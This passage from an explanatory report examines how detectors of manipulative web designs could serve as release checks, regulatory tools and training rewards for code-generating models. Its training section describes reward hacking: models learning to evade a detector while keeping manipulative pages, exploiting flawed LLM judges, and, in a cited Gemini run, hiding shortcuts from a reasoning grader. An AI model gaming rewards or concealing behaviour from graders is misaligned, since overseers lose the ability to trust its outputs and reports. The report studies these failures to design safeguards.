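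The developer also has to decide what result would delay a release. A rise since the last version is the easiest trigger to define. An absolute limit, such as 5% of sign-up forms, depends on what counts as manipulative. The overall rate in *Deception at Scale* could drop by as much as 21 percentage points if colour didn't count. A developer could publish the rate for each pattern and the detector's error rates in a system card, which describes a model's tests and risks.

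### Checking each interface before it goes live

When a check applies to individual pages, every false alarm affects somebody's page, and the errors add up because a page has many components. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of clean components and its errors are independent, a clean page with 20 components has a 0.95^20, or about 36%, chance of passing, so the detector flags about 64% of such pages. To flag only 5% of them, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.26% per component, or one in 390.

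A detector's errors often aren't independent. One that misclassifies a bright colour scheme as manipulation may flag every button on one page and none on the next. Fewer clean pages then fail than if the errors were independent, even though the average is still one false alarm per page.

The table shows what this would mean for an app builder whose customers publish 1,000 pages of 20 components each. In this invented example, 100 of the pages each contain one manipulative component, and the detector finds 90% of those components.

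| | False-alarm rate of 5% | False-alarm rate of 0.25% |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pages flagged (of 900) | 577 | 44 |
| False alarms | 995 | 50 |
| Correct alarms | 90 | 90 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 8% | 64% |
| Review time at two minutes per alarm | 36 hours | 5 hours |

At the higher rate, blocking every flagged page would stop 577 clean ones, and customers would probably demand a way to switch the check off. Warning the customer and letting the page go live would do less damage, but only one warning in 12 would be correct, and people would soon ignore the warnings. Human reviewers could remove most of the false alarms, but this would take about a week's work for every 1,000 pages, and they still wouldn't see the ten patterns the detector missed.

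The right response to an alarm depends on how much harm a missed pattern does compared with acting on a false alarm. If a missed pattern does ten times as much harm, acting is worthwhile when more than one alarm in 11 is correct. The 5% detector falls just short of that. But the harm from a false alarm also depends on the response. Nayak and colleagues consider false alarms a minor problem for AutoBot's browser extension, because users can look at the page and ignore the alarm, whereas a missed pattern may give them a false sense of security. If a false alarm stops a shop from opening, the shop loses sales, so the same alarm may justify a warning but not a block.

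An app builder could respond differently to different tests. Blocking release suits tests that reproduce a fault, such as cancelling a test membership and finding that the database still lists it as active. The page shouldn't go live whether the cancel button is manipulative or merely unfinished. A warning would be enough for a bright "Accept" button beside a faint "Decline". For "Only 3 left", the check could prompt the developer for the source of the number.

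### AutoBot inside Lighthouse

Nayak and colleagues have built a version of the warning approach using Lighthouse, a Google tool that audits the quality of web pages. Lighthouse comes with Chrome's developer tools, and site-building platforms such as Shopify, Wix and Squarespace also use it. The researchers added an audit that takes a screenshot of a page, runs AutoBot on it and includes the findings in the usual Lighthouse report.

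The audit gives a page with no patterns a score of 100 and a page with one pattern 89. A page with more loses ten points per pattern, so two patterns give 80 and ten give 0. Nayak and colleagues chose 89 so that a single pattern would count as a failure.

This means that one false alarm would fail a clean page. Even the most accurate version of AutoBot, which wrongly flagged about 0.8% of harmless elements in its main test, would fail about 16% of clean pages with 20 elements if its errors were independent. The score also treats all patterns alike, so a page with ten slightly faint "Decline" buttons would get 0, while a page with one hidden charge would get 89.

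The audit produces a report but doesn't stop anyone from publishing. Nayak and colleagues suggest building AutoBot into lighthouse-ci, which runs Lighthouse automatically as part of a developer's workflow. A team could then automatically block any new version of its site that gets a failing score.

There is very little evidence that developers would act on such a report. The researchers emailed the developers of 4,492 Shopify sites about the patterns AutoBot had found, asking whether the Lighthouse report was useful and whether the developers would change anything. They received three usable replies, and none of these developers planned to make changes. Two said the decision belonged to the site's owner, and the third wanted to retain customers.

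*New tool illuminates dark website patterns designed to scam you*, a University of Wisconsin-Madison article about AutoBot, reports the team's view that developers are willing to make changes if someone points out the problem. That view comes from earlier research, and the team's own emails didn't confirm it. Nayak and colleagues think the response was low partly because they chose not to mention legal liability, which the emails in the earlier research had mentioned. An unexpected email is also easier to ignore than a failed test in a tool the developer already uses, so the low response is weak evidence of how well a real release check would work. But the replies do suggest that the audit report should go to whoever can approve a change, and that a warning alone won't persuade a company that profits from the pattern.

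Users responded better to warnings. In another study by the same team, 151 people tried mock websites with and without highlights around the manipulative parts. Of these, 56% found the explanations useful and 38% said they would change their behaviour. But the researchers placed the highlights themselves, so the study doesn't show how people would react to false alarms.

### Automatic repair

A check could also try to fix the page. In *Don’t Detect, Just Correct*, Schäfer, Preuschoff and colleagues (2025) skipped detection and gave GPT-4o the code of a web page with the instruction "Make that less manipulative". They then fed the result back with the same instruction, for ten rounds in all. They ran this process five times on each of 26 pages they had made themselves, 22 with manipulative designs and four without.

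The pages were least manipulative after the third round. Later rounds brought no significant improvement and sometimes broke a page. The researchers then wrote a longer first prompt with 12 rules based on the mistakes they had seen. The table shows the results for the manipulative pages after three rounds.

| Result | Short prompt | Prompt with 12 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Removed all the manipulation | 45% | 72% |
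| Removed part of it | 24% | 19% |
| Broke the page, invented facts or changed essential information | 16% | 3% |

The remaining pages were about as manipulative as before or slightly worse.

Some of GPT-4o's changes added new deception. With the short prompt, it often removed guilt-inducing wording from a button but greyed out one option. It also reversed the meaning of a trick question, so that users would choose the opposite of what they wanted, and changed a product's size from XXL to XL. Even with the longer prompt, it sometimes added a promise that customers could cancel a subscription at any time. If the shop didn't allow this, the repaired page would be more misleading than the original.

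The 72% figure is probably optimistic for new pages, because the researchers based the 12 rules on mistakes made with the same 26 designs. Only one researcher rated the results of the longer prompt, whereas two agreed on the ratings for the short one. The designs also covered only seven patterns, all from interface interference and social engineering, which Schäfer and colleagues expected to be the easiest to fix by rewriting a page. They note that changing the page in a user's browser can't fix a pattern that depends on the company's server. This limits an app builder less, since it can also change the server's code.

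Repair also changes the consequences of false alarms. If a detector sends 577 clean pages for repair, the model may rewrite all of them, and a method without detection rewrites every page. Repair's effect on clean pages therefore matters as much as its success rate. Schäfer and colleagues report that the longer prompt made a fair design worse only once after three rounds, which is encouraging, but they tested only four fair designs.

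A second model might catch some of the mistakes. In a bachelor's thesis from the same university group, *Exploring Deceptive Pattern Removal from Websites Using LLM-as-a-Judge*, Hahn (2025) added a judge model that gives feedback on each altered page and controls the rounds of revision. This process removed more patterns than a version without the judge and better preserved the page's information and design.

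Hahn also asked 15 people to make the pages less manipulative themselves. Their changes generally differed from the models', though agreement varied by pattern. Yet they mostly preferred the models' versions to the originals. A developer who accepted every repair would therefore make some changes that users don't consider necessary and miss some that they do.

DPAgent, the system presented in *What You See Is Not What AI Gets*, limits what a repair can do. It works between the user and the website, and after detecting a privacy-related pattern it can take only five kinds of action:

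- display a warning
- highlight important links
- block content
- set cookie choices to match the user's preferences
- tidy the interface, for example by making two buttons equally prominent

On the 418 labelled pages mentioned earlier, DPAgent detected 243 of 282 instances of manipulative patterns and repaired 218, or 77% of the total. Advertisements with no label were the most difficult, partly because DPAgent had trouble finding the matching code. Forty people rated the repairs on a five-point scale, giving them an average of 4.10 for effectiveness and 4.16 for the effect on browsing.

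A "repair" in this count can be a warning or a highlighted link, which may leave the manipulative design on the page. That is reasonable for a tool that protects visitors to someone else's website, but a developer fixing a page before release should remove the pattern. The researchers also checked only the repairs of correctly detected patterns. Their detection scores imply that DPAgent wrongly flagged 43 of the 233 clean pages, or 18%, and they don't report what it did to those pages.

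Repairs can introduce errors, so a developer would need to test the page again. Software could list every price, promise, button and default setting that had changed, for the developer to approve. This would catch a right to cancel that the repair had invented more reliably than asking a model whether the new page looks less manipulative.

### What regulators need from a detector

Developers of detectors often suggest that regulators could use their tools. *What I'm Interested in is Something that Violates the Law* (Rossi and Parkin, 2026) reports interviews with nine people who do regulatory work in the European Union. Three were from consumer protection agencies, three from data protection agencies, and one each from a business, a policy-making organisation and a non-governmental organisation. They described enforcement as a seven-step process, though not every agency follows every step.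 The table applies the steps to a countdown that may be fake.

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Prevention | The agency publishes guidance on countdowns |
| Sweep | Software records countdowns on thousands of sites |
| Screening | Staff choose a few cases, guided by complaints, priorities or company size |
| Further information | Investigators ask the company when the offer really ends |
| Establishing a violation | Lawyers compare the evidence with a specific legal provision |
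| Action | The company gets a chance to fix the page, or a fine |
| Follow-up | The agency checks later whether the countdown has returned |

Detectors are most useful in the sweep and the screening, where they can help regulators choose which sites to look at more closely. But flagging more problems doesn't necessarily lead to more enforcement. One interviewee said that regulators "cannot fine 30,000 businesses even in 100 years". Agencies usually investigate one sector or a few clear infringements at a time, so a detector that reports weak signs of 20 different patterns may only give them more to sort through.

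Detecting a dark pattern doesn't prove a violation, because the law has its own definitions. One consumer protection official said that "even the mentioning of a dark pattern doesn't mean anything to me". Investigators have to show that a particular screen breaches a particular provision, and court decisions often leave the answer unclear. Preselected consent boxes are a relatively easy case, since the EU's highest court has ruled that they don't produce valid consent. It is much harder to match a rule to a button that is only brighter than the one next to it.

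The interface may also not contain the evidence needed to prove deception. To prove that a low-stock message is false, investigators need the company's stock records, which they may have to demand or obtain through an inspection. Interviewees expected that companies trying to avoid scrutiny might move their deception onto the server, where a scan of the page can't detect it.

A company can challenge the evidence in court, so investigators need to know how a tool produced it. They want time-stamped recordings, a record of every processing step, and results that others can reproduce. Reproducing a result can depend on details such as the choice of browser. Several investigators preferred open-source software because they could inspect it, adapt it and avoid a slow purchasing process. Investigators also have to keep investigations confidential, which makes it difficult to send pages to an outside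 company's model.

Rossi and Parkin checked nine published approaches against these needs, including AidUI, UIGuard, DPGuard and DeceptiLens. All could help with a sweep, but only those specialising in cookie banners also linked their findings closely to legal violations. Most of the data the tools collected had no timestamps.

The interviewees disagreed about language models. One was surprised that a model had found more possible patterns than the agency's staff, and thought it often raised good points, even though the staff rejected some of its findings. Others distrusted the models' output, and one said a tool had wrongly reported information as missing. None thought legal decisions could rely on automated tools alone. The sample is small, and the interviews took place in early 2025, before the current generation of models. However, better models wouldn't remove the need for company records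 or legal judgment.

A release check can rely on weaker evidence than a regulator needs to justify a fine, because a developer can redesign a doubtful button with little work. The developer would still benefit from keeping the records investigators want, including the version of the page, the time, the detector's settings, the evidence for each alarm and the name of the person who dismissed it. If a regulator later asked about a countdown, the developer could show what it had tested and why it had approved the design.

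### Legal duties

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act prohibits interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. As the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains, it applies only to online platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks. It also excludes practices that EU consumer law or data protection law already covers. A small shop that sells its own shoes on a generated site is not an online platform, so Article 25 doesn't apply to it.

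The shop does have duties under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which prohibits misleading and aggressive practices by any business that targets consumers in the EU. However, the directive predates subscription-based digital services and in-app purchases, as the European Commission, the EU's executive body, acknowledges in its proposal to replace it, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

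Article 10 of the proposal would prohibit all businesses with an online interface from designing, organising or operating it in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". The ban covers operating an interface as well as designing one, so a shop would apparently be responsible for a manipulative page even if a model had written it. It is less clear when the company that supplied the model would share that responsibility.

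An annex would list designs that are unfair in all circumstances. According to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026), the banned practices would include false claims that a product is almost sold out. The list would make release checks easier to write because developers could test for each entry, but the tests would need regular updates because the Commission could add designs without a new law. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome this power and want it to cover the proposal's entire blacklist, including offline practices. They also point to a separate ban on any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the new digital rules.

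The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for widespread infringements across the EU, but the Digital Fairness Act is not yet law. The Commission published the proposal on 11 November 2026, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had yet to take positions on it. The rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force, which the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog considers a short time for companies to redesign their interfaces.

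California's privacy law is narrower, because it covers only choices about personal information, but its regulations are easier to turn into tests. Agreement obtained through a dark pattern doesn't count as consent. The more private option must not take longer or be harder to use than the less private one, and a browsing agent can count the steps for each. The business's intent is a factor in whether a design is a dark pattern, but it isn't decisive, so a company couldn't excuse a manipulative design just by saying that nobody had asked the model for one.

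## Could a detector's verdict be used to train code-generating models?

A developer could lower a model's training score whenever a detector finds a manipulative pattern in a page the model generated. Nobody appears to have published a test of this, although three recent systems already train models based on how their generated pages look. The main risk is that the model would learn to evade the detector while still producing manipulative pages.

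### How models learn from rendered pages

Reinforcement learning for web code repeats one loop. The model writes several pages for the same prompt, software renders them in a browser, and a grader scores each one. Training then makes the code of the better pages more likely. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each page with the others in its group:

advantage = (page's reward − group's average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

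Training makes the model more likely to generate a page with a positive advantage and less likely to generate one with a negative advantage. A page that scores 0.8 has a positive advantage if its group averages 0.6, but a negative one if the group averages 0.9. The same advantage applies to all the code in a page, so the model needs many groups to learn which button or sentence affected the score.

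*ReLook* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a multimodal language model as the grader. The grader receives the prompt, the code and three screenshots taken over about two seconds, and a page gets zero if any screenshot fails. The code-generating model can also get advice from the grader and revise its page. Training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 21.6 to 27.9 out of 100 on a test scored by a different grader. Five people also compared pages from the original and trained models on 100 tasks, without knowing which model had made which page. The majority preferred the trained model's page on 50 tasks and the original's on 20.

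*WebGen-R1* (Jiang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) trained a model of the same size to build multi-page sites. The reward is zero if required files are missing or the code doesn't build. Otherwise it is GPT-4o's rating of the site's appearance from 0 to 5, plus 0.1 for running without errors and 0.1 for a correctly formatted plan. The share of sites that rendered rose from 31% to 96%, and the share that passed functional tests rose from 1.6% to 29.2%. Training the model to imitate 600 examples written by GPT-4.1 had already raised the functional figure to 20% before reinforcement learning began.

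The model improved most on what the reward measured. Its appearance score of 3.94 was slightly higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 3.90, but Claude's sites passed the functional tests about twice as often. GPT-4o supplied both the training reward and the final appearance score, so the 3.94 may partly reflect GPT-4o's own preferences. However, three developers' ratings of 101 sites correlated fairly well with the reward (0.76).

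*AesCode* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write slides, posters and dashboards in HTML and CSS. The reward combined six rule-based checks, such as whether the required text is present, with a checklist of yes/no questions that a multimodal model answers from the rendered image. The method compares each of these seven scores separately with those of other outputs in the group, then averages the results, so that an easy check doesn't outweigh a hard one. The smaller model's overall score rose from 51.9 to 82.9. When the researchers replaced the checklist with a single overall rating, the visual part of the score fell from 75.8 to 68.9. A detector that answers specific questions, such as "is the paid option preselected?", might therefore provide better rewards than one that rates how manipulative a page is.

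### What the current rewards leave out

None of these three rewards penalises manipulation, and there appears to be no published reward for web code that does. The closest precedent is A11YN, a 2025 system that rewards a model for writing accessible code. Mehta and colleagues cite it and propose using their small detector, trained by reinforcement learning, to provide a reward, but they haven't tested this.

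The existing rewards may encourage some manipulative designs. The score from WebGen-R1's grader reflects colour, visual hierarchy and how well the site fits the request. A bright "Accept" beside a faint "Decline" could score well on hierarchy, and a page that pushes visitors to subscribe could seem to fit a request for more subscribers. Business-oriented prompts already make manipulative patterns more common, so the concern is plausible, but nobody appears to have measured manipulation before and after training with such rewards.

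Adding a penalty would require deciding when emphasis becomes manipulative. Mehta and colleagues' list of interface problems includes both visual misdirection and a lack of emphasis, where every button looks the same. A model trained to avoid both would have to make the main button stand out, except when that choice serves the company at the user's expense. Their detector also handles misdirection worse than any other manipulative pattern.

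### Subtracting a penalty

The obvious extension of these rewards is:

reward = quality − weight × verdict

The verdict is 1 if the detector raises an alarm and 0 if it doesn't. The weight determines how much quality the model must give up for an alarm.

Suppose a model writes four cancellation dialogs with quality scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. Only the highest-scoring one is manipulative, and the weight is 0.5. The table shows each dialog's reward and how far it is from the group's average.

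| Page | Quality | Reward if the detector catches A | Difference from average | Reward if the detector misses A | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (manipulative) | 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.175 | 0.9 | +0.2 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.8 | +0.225 | 0.8 | +0.1 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | +0.025 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.075 | 0.5 | −0.2 |

If the detector catches page A, training discourages it and favours B. If the detector misses it, training favours A most and makes the harmless page C less likely. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which gives A an advantage of about −1.18 when it is caught and +1.26 when it is missed, so a miss encourages A almost as strongly as a catch discourages it.

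This example also gives a minimum for the detector's recall. Page A's quality is about 0.27 above the average of the other three, so the penalty must lower its score by more than that on average. With a weight of 0.5, the detector must catch pages like A more than 53% of the time, or more than 63% if it also wrongly flags 10% of clean pages. The browsing agent that audited data brokers found only about 40% of hidden information. With that recall, the penalty would not stop training from favouring page A.

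A larger weight would compensate for low recall but make false alarms more damaging. Suppose the detector misses A and wrongly flags B. With a weight of 0.5, B's reward drops to 0.3, which is 0.275 below the new average. The false alarm also gives A a larger boost by lowering the average, which A's reward now exceeds by 0.325.

Browsing agents are also too expensive to use on every page. Training the smaller AesCode model involved scoring about 410,000 pages (128 prompts × 8 pages × 400 steps). The data-broker audit cost $0.52 per site, and at that rate checking every page would cost about $213,000. Jiang and colleagues rejected agents as graders because of their cost and unreliability. Detectors that examine one page are cheaper, but they can't penalise patterns that span several pages.

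### Why tolerable errors grow under training

A release check doesn't change what the model writes, but when a detector is used in training, its errors affect which pages the model writes next. In the worked group, a recall of 53% was enough only because misses were assumed to be random. In practice, a detector usually misses some versions of a pattern much more often than others, and training can shift the model towards the versions it misses most.

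Suppose a model writes two versions of a guilt-inducing decline button. The detector catches 90% of the blatant ones and 10% of the subtle ones. This invented table shows what could happen if no page contains both:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with the blatant version | 10% | 1% |
| Pages with the subtle version | 2% | 12% |
| True rate | 12% | 13% |
| Rate the detector reports | 9.2% | 2.1% |

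Manipulation would have become slightly more common, but the rate measured by the detector would have fallen by more than three quarters. The detector's recall would have dropped from 77% to 16% because the pages had changed, even though the detector had not. A developer who looked only at the training curve would think the penalty had worked.

False alarms can also change what the model builds. If the detector flags every countdown, the model may stop warning bank customers that they are about to be signed out. If the detector flags most cancellation dialogs, the model may learn to avoid the penalty by leaving out cancellation altogether, which would obstruct users more than a manipulative dialog would.

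Li and colleagues saw this kind of avoidance while developing ReLook. They first penalised the model for revisions that made a page worse, and it then revised less often. They replaced the penalty with a rule that accepted only revisions that improved the score. This is the only evidence of exploitation here that comes from training on web code.

### Evidence from other tasks

In other areas, researchers have studied more closely how models exploit automated judges. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model on maths problems, with another language model judging the answers. The judges wrongly accepted certain kinds of empty or meaningless answer, and the researchers wanted to predict which of these flaws the model would exploit first.

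In 12 of the 36 main runs, the model came to exploit the judge. In just six of those 12, the kind of bad answer it exploited first was the one the judge accepted most often. In all 12, it was the kind with the highest product of how often the model produced it before training and how often the judge accepted it.

A judge's accuracy was a poor guide to whether it could safely supply rewards. Of two related judges, the one with 98% accuracy on ordinary answers was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, while the one with 93% accuracy was exploited in only one of three. Similarly, the detector with the best F1 could be the worst choice for training if its few errors involve patterns that the model often produces.

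Blocking a known flaw didn't solve the problem either. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs, always rejecting one kind of bad answer in each. In two of them, they rejected the kind that the model had originally exploited first. The model exploited another kind instead, 10 steps later in one run and 20 steps later in the other, out of 300 steps.

These findings may not apply directly to web pages. The original maths model produced bad answers of this sort so rarely (19 in about 175,000) that the researchers had to add them to its training examples. Without that step, no exploitation occurred. Models already produce manipulative patterns often, so this step would be unnecessary for web pages. However, an accepted empty answer earned full marks in the maths experiment, while a manipulative page that the detector missed would only avoid a penalty. The page would benefit only if its quality was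 also higher than that of the other pages in its group.

Exploitation in the maths runs occurred only on hard problems, where few answers earned a reward, so each bad answer that was accepted got a large advantage. The closest equivalent for web pages might be a prompt that asks for as many sign-ups as possible. If the detector flagged seven of eight pages, the one it missed would get a much larger advantage than an unflagged page would get if only one of the eight were flagged.

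Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, studied models that answer questions about images and must refuse unsafe requests. As the smallest model trained on a crude reward, its reward rose but its answers got worse. A much larger model, acting as judge, classed 43% of the smallest model's answers as exploiting the reward. The judge classed 18% of answers this way for a model 16 times the size of the smallest, but 55% of that model's answers were still worse than before reinforcement learning. When the reward also compared answers with a reference, those two figures fell to 12% and 26%.

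Adding checks didn't always reduce exploitation. When Yao and colleagues added a keyword check for visual evidence, exploitation by the smallest model rose from 25.5% to 27.7% on clear cases and from 30.6% to 36.7% on ambiguous ones. A check by a multimodal model reduced exploitation, but the researchers tested it on questions about charts, so the two results aren't directly comparable. By analogy with the ambiguous cases, a penalty for contested patterns such as bright buttons would probably be easier to exploit than one for restarting timers.

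### The risk of penalising design rationales

A model's statement that a red banner in its design "creates urgency" seems like useful evidence of manipulation, and the human coders for *Deception at Scale* used such statements. But if a developer also penalised the model for these statements, the model could keep the banner and describe it as "clear and energetic" instead.

Google observed something similar in a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to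 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the grader had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give this as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

The run didn't involve web design, and private reasoning is different from an explanation written for a reader. But a design rationale is probably at least as easy to reword as private reasoning. A penalty on rationales could also damage later audits, because coders who rely on rationales would find fewer patterns even if the pages were the same. It would be safer to keep the rationale away from the grader and use it only to find pages that people should examine.

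### Remedies

A developer can check for exploitation with a second detector that isn't used in training. ReLook used different models for training and evaluation, whereas WebGen-R1 used the same one. If the training detector finds a large drop in manipulation and the second detector finds no drop, the model has probably learned to avoid triggering the first. The second detector should work differently, for example by testing the page's behaviour, because two similar models may miss the same patterns. The developer should also use it sparingly, because repeatedly choosing the model version that scores best on it amounts to training against it too.

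People would still have to check a random sample of pages that neither detector flagged. Suppose 5% of unflagged pages are manipulative before training and 15% afterwards. Reviewers would need to label about 140 pages from each stage for an 80% chance of detecting the rise. That is very few compared with the hundreds of thousands of pages used in training, so a developer could repeat the check several times during a run and stop training if the rate rose. The reviewers should also note missing features, such as a way to cancel on a membership page.

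Before training starts, the developer could also apply Lyu and colleagues' method by having people label a few hundred of the model's pages. Patterns that the model often produces and the detector often misses would be the main concern, especially if pages containing them also score highly for quality.

Combining rules with a model would make some patterns harder to disguise. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, argues that a model's approval should never overrule a rejection by a mechanical check. Wahi's evidence comes from running systems that automatically rewrite prompts, mostly for reviewing contracts. In one case, a rewrite left the judge without scoring instructions, and the error rate fell because the software replaced the judge's unreadable answers with a default score. A web developer could make the same mistake by treating a page that crashes the detector as clean.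 The page should get no reward until the detector has returned a verdict.

Rules should test what the page does wherever possible. A model can avoid a list of suspicious phrases by rewording them, but a countdown clock that restarts when the page reloads will fail a reload test. The model could still write a clock that ends on time while the offer continues, so the developer would need to keep adding rules. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a method for chat replies that adds penalties during training as new exploits appear. In its experiments, a repeated pattern kept spreading until a penalty explicitly covered it, so the method reacts after exploitation has begun.

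Another option is to train on preference pairs, which show the model two versions of the same page and teach it to make the better one more likely. Mehta and colleagues' process already produces suitable pairs, because it creates a second version of a page by adding a known pattern. People could inspect a fixed set of pairs before training, and the model could not search for new blind spots in a detector during training. But the model might learn to avoid only patterns as obvious as the planted ones. There appears to be no published test of preference pairs for manipulative design.

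Filtering the training data is simpler still. Suppose 3,000 of 10,000 example pages are manipulative, and a detector catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the clean ones. Removing every flagged page would leave 600 manipulative pages among 6,900, cutting their share from 30% to about 9%. The detector would run only once, and the model couldn't adapt its pages to get past it. People could check every page by hand in a small set such as WebGen-R1's 600 examples. This would be worth doing because GPT-4.1's components in *Deception at Scale* often contained manipulative patterns.

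After filtering, the 600 remaining pages would mostly contain the patterns the detector misses, and they might include too few examples of cancellation or checkout. Later reinforcement learning could also bring the patterns back if they raised the quality score. Lyu and colleagues cite earlier research on code in which cheating resurfaced during reinforcement learning even though examples of it made up only 1% of the training data.

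### The case for trying it

Leaving manipulation out of the reward may encourage it, because developers already train models on appearance and on how well a page fits the request, and some manipulative designs may score well on both. In *Deception at Scale*, telling a model not to manipulate had a modest effect at best. A penalty with known flaws could still be better than no penalty.

Exploitation is not inevitable. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, one judge almost never accepted a bad answer, and the model never exploited that judge. Their training runs also lacked a common safeguard, used for both ReLook and WebGen-R1, that penalises a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Yao and colleagues found that better rewards reduced exploitation at every model size they tested.

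A first version of the training penalty could cover only patterns that a program can test or that a detector recognises reliably in unedited pages. Restarting timers and guilt-inducing decline buttons would be good candidates, but button colours would not. The penalty's weight could start just high enough to cancel the advantage the pattern gives a page.

The experiment would need fairly little computing power, since Jiang and colleagues trained WebGen-R1 on eight graphics processors. A team could train three copies of the same small model: one on quality alone, one with the penalty, and one on quality after filtering its examples. People who didn't know which copy had written each page would label manipulative patterns in a random sample and test whether the pages still worked. If they found such patterns in 30% of the first copy's pages and 15% of the second's, and both copies' cancellation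 flows worked equally well, the penalty would have helped. If only the detector's count had fallen, the model would have learned to evade the detector.
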